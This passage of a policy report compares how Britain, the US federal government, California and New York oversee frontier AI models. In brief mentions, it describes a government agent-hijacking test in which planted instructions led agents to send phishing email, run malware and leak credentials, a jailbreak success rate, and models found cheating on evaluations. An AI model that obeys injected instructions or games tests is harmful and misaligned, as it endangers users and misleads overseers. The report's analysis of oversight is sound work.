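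Those arrangements separate investigation from enforcement, and both deal with events that have already happened. When a new aircraft needs approval, by contrast, the same regulator reviews the evidence, watches some of the tests and decides whether the aircraft may fly. In the best-known failure of that system, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died. The failure had little to do with regulators holding too many roles. If anything, it is a reason to give the enforcer more in-house technical skill.

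Nuclear regulation supports the same conclusion. A single organisation, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, assesses reactor designs, inspects sites, grants licences and can order a plant to stop. The industry's famous separation was between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until the mid-1970s, when Congress broke it up because critics no longer trusted it to regulate.

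The precedents strongly support separating the enforcer from the people who promote an industry, and having confidential reports go to someone who cannot punish the reporter. They give much weaker support for taking testing away from the enforcer. Britain's current arrangement looks poor on the first point, because the minister who speaks for AISI is also responsible for keeping Britain "at the forefront of AI innovation", in the words of his October statement. A regulator outside his control would fix that, whether or not it did its own testing.

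AISI investigated July's incident itself, which is another reason for a separate body. Its investigation was candid, but if a law covers testers, someone other than AISI has to apply it to AISI.

A reasonable compromise would give a small regulator the legal power to obtain models and stop releases, and enough technical staff to question what developers tell it. The regulator could commission AISI to run the tests. Developers could still talk to AISI informally, provided the law specified which findings AISI had to pass on. That line would be difficult to draw, because developers will treat AISI as part of the regulator if it must report every dangerous capability, but if it can withhold any, the regulator could approve a model that government scientists know to be dangerous.

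### Objections and replies

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is hard to answer. The clause would be the first British power over frontier developers, and the Commons had no chance to examine it in committee. The UK Parliament lists memoranda from June and August in which the government explained to peers why ministers needed delegated powers, but both predate the AI clause. Ministers can reply that the July incidents and the American request changed the situation after the Commons had finished, and that technical detail belongs in regulations because it will date quickly. The point about technical detail is a good reason to leave test methods to regulations, but it does not explain why Parliament should leave open which companies the law applies to, especially when Kidron had raised that question in August.

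The worry about foreign firms is really about bargaining power. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026) describes two levels of maximum penalty in the bill before the AI clause: the higher of £10 million or 2 per cent of global turnover, and, at the upper level, the higher of £17 million or 4 per cent. If the upper level applied to developers, the largest fine for a company with annual turnover *T* would be

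max(£17 million, 0.04 × *T*)

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover passes £425 million, and the leading developers' turnover is many times that. A company with a turnover of £40 billion could be fined £1.6 billion. Britain produces only about 3 per cent of the world's output. If the company's sales followed that pattern, it would earn about £1.2 billion a year in Britain, so one maximum fine would exceed a year of its British revenue. This gives the company a strong reason to comply with a request that costs little to meet, such as sharing test results, but a reason to leave Britain if compliance is expensive.

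Leaving would hurt Britain more than it would hurt most developers. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools that week to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Parliament has done little to reduce Britain's dependence on such tools. In June MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

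Britain has some leverage beyond fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have offices in London, and AISI's free expertise has some value to them. A developer that withdrew from Britain over a testing requirement would also have to explain the decision to customers in the EU, where the law already requires evaluations of the most capable models. If British requirements closely matched European ones, they would add little work, so a threat to withdraw over them would be less believable. None of this would persuade a reluctant Chinese developer of open-weight models to cooperate.

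Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith treats this as evidence that regulatory friction is already reducing Britain's access to models.

But Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused the 7 per cent. Data protection and online safety rules may account for some of it, as may commercial decisions about where to launch first. The EU has much stricter rules, and its figure is only four points higher. If those rules caused the whole difference, a similarly strict British law would hold up about four more releases in every hundred. This is a rough estimate based on two numbers, but it falls far short of a general withdrawal.

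An average like this can also mislead in the other direction, because it gives a minor update the same weight as a model that could find flaws in a hospital's network, and lumps together a week's delay and a refusal to release. If the few missing models are the most capable ones, 7 per cent could matter a great deal. Mythos 5.1 would fit that description, though the American government's priorities explain the wait for it better than anything in British law.

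### AISI's letter of 29 November

While Parliament dealt with the bill, AISI's two directors sent a four-page letter directly to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham received it on a Sunday, read from it to a committee of senior MPs the next afternoon, and had it published the same day. Government research bodies rarely address public warnings to the head of their own government, and Burnham told the MPs that he had taken considerable advice before raising this one.

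In their letter, the directors were mainly concerned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This concern led them to give a heavily hedged warning about oversight and control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on stronger systems.

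AISI did not predict that people would lose control of AI, and nobody has a good way to estimate the probability. Its warning about safety methods has stronger support, from its own results on safeguards and monitoring.

The warning also shows the limits of AISI's access. Developers use AI to build AI during internal deployment, but AISI's voluntary arrangements mostly provide finished models shortly before launch, so it is poorly placed to observe this research. To measure how much AI is accelerating the work, testers would need to see how a company uses its models, how much computing power it gives them and how closely its staff check the results. The cyber clause would not clearly provide that access either, because no British hospital or power company depends on a developer's internal experiments.

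In one of his four principles, Burnham suggested that independent experts could check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked whether the companies would accept such principles. According to the transcript Byrne published, he pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed.

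He did not announce a British law to require it. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency, and Byrne's committee has opened a call for evidence on a matching global convention. An agreement that included the United States could solve the problem Britain had in September, because Washington would have accepted in advance that British testers should see American models. But it would take at least several months to negotiate, and the main concern in the letter was how much could change in that time.

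## The United States: a small civilian evaluator and a classified test

In September 2026 the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI did. One of those agencies is a civilian centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has about an eighth of AISI's budget and no longer publishes its results. The other main tester is the National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's electronic intelligence agency, whose director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need a government review. Developers submit models to both agencies voluntarily. The government can also stop a model, as Anthropic found in June, but that power comes from export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

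### A testing centre inside a standards agency

The civilian centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 30 October that year, President Joe Biden signed an executive order telling the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, then set up the institute there. NIST is a measurement laboratory that keeps the country's official time and publishes widely used encryption standards. Engineers trust it, but it has almost no power to enforce its advice.

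Biden's order also required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. President Trump ended this requirement when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

The institute survived, and so did the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, which gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing any information about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

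In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. British ministers had given AISI a similar instruction four months earlier. The current name dates from autumn 2026, when Trump decided that the government should call AI "super intelligence". NIST also changed the title of its main AI web page to *Super intelligence*.

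CAISI's best-known evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them.

To measure agent hijacking, the testers gave AI agents an ordinary job and planted an attacker's instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

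The difference between 94 and 8 per cent is far too large to be chance, and it is useful to a business choosing a model. It is a much weaker guide to what determined attackers could do, because they would try more than one common jailbreak, and with an open-weight model they can remove the safeguards altogether. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives and how much they cost to run, so the evaluation was partly about competition with China.

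### A year without a permanent director

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. If each specialist costs $250,000 in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people. AISI has more than twice that number of technical staff.

The centre's leadership also changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but changed its mind while he was still completing the paperwork (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, who resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). MeriTalk identified NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head, and Raman was still doing both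 jobs in November.

CAISI stopped publishing reports at about the same time. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre because of national security concerns. Later that month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked officials to let CAISI publish again where possible. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products through its work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He also wanted the NSA to keep its role and the two agencies to work together.

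Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

The optimistic reading is easier to test because the budget is public, and it has so far stayed at $10 million. The pessimistic reading is hard to confirm or rule out because CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations. If it did, outside researchers could repeat some of them and notice results that looked too favorable, but without them researchers cannot tell whether anyone has interfered.

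### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Newsday, he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. The first sets out the policy, and most of the second deals with defending computer networks. The second section provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws and fix them. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence.

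Section 3 sets up the review of frontier models. Clause (a) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold past which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models pass, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber security agency. CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role.

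Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and repair their weaknesses before the public gets it.

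The 30 days count back from the release to partners, not the public release. If partners had the model for a month before the public did, the government would get access about two months before the public. That is a long time by AISI's standards and enough for a good set of hacking tests, but too short for an uplift trial in biology.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer that skips the review breaks no rule in the order. But the clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and those powers mattered ten days later.

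Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer would have to rely on another law.

### What the order leaves out

Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model that was very good at helping a novice make a pathogen could still fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at cyber tasks. The test was therefore narrower than the mandate of CAISI, the agency that was passed over, which had included biology since 2025. The benchmark also omits loss of control, so a tendency to break instructions would not make a model covered, though a model that passed the threshold on its hacking ability would at least get a government review.

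Internal deployment is a larger gap. The review starts when a company plans to give a model to outsiders, so it would not have covered the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face hack.

Officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc reported, but kept it private. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or a start date. According to Semafor, the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them.

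A few details have leaked. Fortune (2026) describes reports that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments during the 30 days, log all access and limit their use by the developer's own employees. If the reports are accurate, the framework partly addresses internal deployment, but only for a month and only if the company chooses to submit the model. The restriction on employees could also discourage companies from submitting models, because a developer that relies on its newest model to write its code would lose that help for up to 30 days.

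Some open-weight developers complained instead that they did not know whether they could submit a model or what that would involve. They also feared that customers would switch to closed products that looked government-approved. The review fits open-weight developers badly because it is designed for models that go to a few partners before everyone else. A developer could still show the government an open model before publishing its weights. That review would arguably be the most valuable, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

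### Stopping a model with export law

On 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, relayed by News Times (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026). It could not easily have kept them running only for Americans, because AI companies rarely know their users' nationality.

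The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Those regulations let officials send one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without a public notice or a vote, and officials often use it to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described the method as familiar but its breadth in this case as unprecedented.

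Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, on exports that could support military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulation is a poor fit for the letter, which also covered people with no obvious connection to Russian or Chinese military intelligence, such as a student in Paris.

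A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Sending a model's weights to another country almost certainly does. Under a rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

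The government's best argument is that access may gradually transfer the technology if a foreign laboratory trains its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. However, the deemed-export rule excludes software in machine-readable form, even though a patient engineer can reverse-engineer it. If the chance of laborious copying does not make ordinary software a controlled release, it ought not to make access to a model one either. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing is novel and uncertain, which seems right. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

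Anthropic said that the government was worried about ways of jailbreaking the models, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Outsiders could not check this account because the government did not publish its reasons. If Anthropic was right, banning two models gave little protection, since an attacker could use another company's model. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether officials had tested rival models to the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted.

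Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The restriction was temporary, but it seems to have changed how companies understood "voluntary". On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

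Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government to approve which partners could use their cyber models. The White House still called participation voluntary.

### The White House Accord

The September accord moved some of the work to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it on 29 September, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the signatories' promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

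Trump then appointed a Super Intelligence Force to deal with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks and government oversight (*US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, The Business Times, 2026), so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. It began by telling developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

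On 3 December the group and the companies agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

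Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the roadmaps should cover biosecurity as well as cyber security, and that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore nominally covers the two dangers that Executive Order 14409 omits, but the controls apply in "critical areas" that nobody has defined. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but they have no deadline for completing the audit or fully implementing the controls.

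The accord has no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as nonbinding, and the administration has not explained how it will check that companies comply. The Federal Trade Commission might provide some pressure, because it can already sue a company for deceiving its customers. A developer would be taking a real legal risk if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

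Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The minimum standards due in January could become a starting point. But if each company writes its own standards, the government may have six to choose from.

### Auditors that companies choose

Under the accord, each developer picks its own auditor. Companies generally pick their own financial auditors too, but those auditors follow detailed public rules and can lose their licence for ignoring them. AI auditing has no agreed rules yet, so an audit depends heavily on which auditor the developer hires.

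Suppose a model has a serious problem that any single auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing. If a company hires one at random, it gets a clean report 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose that it asks five auditors for a preliminary opinion and hires the most favourable. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one misses the problem is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The company can get a clean report two-thirds of the time without anyone lying. In practice, auditors would tend to miss the same problems, which would reduce that chance, but they would also know that a harsh report might lose them the next contract.

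A two-year experiment in another industry provides good evidence that this pressure matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

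Measuring smoke is much simpler than evaluating a frontier model, but the remedy would transfer quite easily. The Super Intelligence Force could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them, and the companies could pay into a common fund.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

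OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

With an employee's access, these assessors can watch how a company uses an unreleased model from week to week, which government testers usually cannot do. The trouble at OpenAI in May started during this kind of internal use. METR can also publish its findings, which CAISI no longer does, so the American public may now learn more about frontier models from a nonprofit that the companies let in than from its own government.

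The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, however. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and they have no power to stop anything. Redactions can also remove a good deal, and British MPs have complained about Anthropic's. A public tester with a legal right of access would be harder to exclude, but it would need people as skilled as METR's, and CAISI could not hire many of them on $10 million a year.

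### One agency, one secret test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because it gives the NSA's director a leading role in setting the standard and also the final decision about which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the process can catch it. Testers at AISI have found broken tasks, faulty set-ups and models that cheated, so mistakes are likely.

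The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the models, while federal officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI companies. The NSA is part of that department, so the centres would be better at resisting pressure from a developer than at telling the NSA that its test was wrong. CAISI would be more independent of the NSA but less independent of the White House.

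The NSA's defenders can point out that few organisations know as much about hacking. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. If the tasks were public, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry American officials most.

That argument is a reason to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the threshold. It does not explain why the rest of the August framework is secret, including how a company applies and what happens to its data. De Mooy (2026) criticised the framework's secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework, and ARI (2026) released the letter.

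The case for secrecy is weakest for the choice of trusted partners. These partners get a powerful hacking tool before their rivals do, and there are no public criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee and refusing it to the Democratic one. The committees are not critical infrastructure, but an official could just as easily favour one bank over another. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about the benchmark.

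Critics disagree about whether the system is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might refuse to take part, the threshold might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. It also notes that collecting details of so many models in government systems would create a target for thieves. The Center for American Progress thinks the system is already voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

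Both criticisms can be right. The order itself gives officials no way to obtain even a dangerous model from a company that refuses to cooperate, but export law gives them great power over a company that depends on foreign customers, even if the evidence against its model is thin. A careful developer therefore can't tell which results would lead to a restriction or what it would have to fix. A developer that was willing to go to court might win, but only after its model had spread.

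The administration can answer that speed matters. The Commerce Department acted within days of the models' release, faster than any public rulemaking could have. Trump's critics also sometimes overlook that the voluntary approach predates this administration. Biden's White House obtained voluntary promises of safety testing in 2023, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order (Fortune, 2026), but their support counts for less because the order imposed no duties on them.

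### Bills in Congress

DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress, one of the government's sharpest critics, wants something similar. It would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but require disclosure and allow a court to review the decision. Both proposals would require Congress to act.

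Congress has several proposals before it but has not passed a law requiring frontier models to be submitted for testing. The most prominent proposal is a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and provide for security testing of frontier models. It would also temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). That provision may be harder to pass than the rest.

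The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would instead support voluntary standards, evaluation tools and places to test AI. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the summer of 2026, are early attempts to deal with dangerous models more directly.

In its own blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise to test for some dangers, and that a national system should build on the company's existing work with CAISI. Khan (2026) describes one of OpenAI's proposals, which would turn recent state laws into federal ones, as "reverse federalism". OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which would be useful under almost any of these bills because none of them would work without people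 who can test a model.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

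## California and New York: legal duties overseen by existing state agencies

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Both laws impose duties on the companies that train the largest models, but neither created a public body to test those models. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services in California and will report to the Department of Financial Services in New York.

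### Who California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

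The law would not cover the model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier explanation of training compute. Its pre-training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 36 per cent of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, the developer would need this many training tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

That is 42 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the example. The developer could also cross the threshold by using nearly twice as much computing power for later training as for pre-training. Training the small student model distilled from this model would use less than 1 per cent of the threshold. The teacher's training probably would not count towards the student's total, because the student is a separate model rather than a modified version of the teacher.

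According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded SB 53's threshold when the law passed, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's models did not, even though they performed poorly in CAISI's hijacking tests. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

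The revenue test leaves a different gap. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a very large model without counting as a large developer. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophic risk. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

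- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws set a numerical threshold for how severe the harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people. That harm is far above the threshold, but the developer must still judge whether the chance is "material", and a court might disagree years later.

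The list is also narrower than it looks. If a hacker used a model to black out a city and directed it at every step, the attack would fall outside the second category because a human oversaw it. An AI system that crashed a power grid through an ordinary fault might not count either, since it would not be committing a crime or evading control. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. That exclusion is sensible for a textbook fact, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a usable laboratory plan that a model assembles from scattered papers.

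### What developers must publish and report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards, how the company uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles internal deployment. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these, but the company must comply with its own framework, so previously voluntary promises become enforceable once they are written into it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. They can also weaken a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

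Developers must publish a transparency report for each new model by the day they release it. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include this information in the system cards that most of them already publish. Because the report can appear on release day, outsiders may have no time to object before the model is released.

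The law requires less public disclosure about internal deployment. In July 2025, the bill would still have required companies to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, which the Carnegie Endowment noted no major developer was doing. The final law requires only that developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every quarter.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, but only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is the weak point, as the Hugging Face case showed. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, or to harm on the catastrophic scale, so a thief might have the model for months before the developer has to report the theft.

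Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. If an employee sues, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments had narrowed it. An engineer outside the safety team is covered only by the older state law, which protects employees only when they report illegal conduct.

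### No one to check the answers

The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under 18 hours, and one with $20 billion does so in 26 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry either company more than the fine.

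SB 53 gives neither office the right to test a model or inspect a developer's computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable account, describing an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

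The text of the law better supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's position. The attorney general can punish a false statement only after someone discovers that it is false, and the law exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models.

Hiring will be hard. One co-writer, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, while another went to Anthropic and an adviser went to OpenAI.

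### New York puts the office inside its financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was stricter as first drafted. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to its broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

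The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with California's. They removed the ban on release, the requirement for outside audits and the protection for whistleblowers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk now match those in SB 53, so New York's law would not cover the 400-billion-parameter model either. The two laws differ mainly in who administers them and how quickly developers must report (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

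| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from knowing, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Registration of large developers | None | At least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
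| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | Some safety staff | None |

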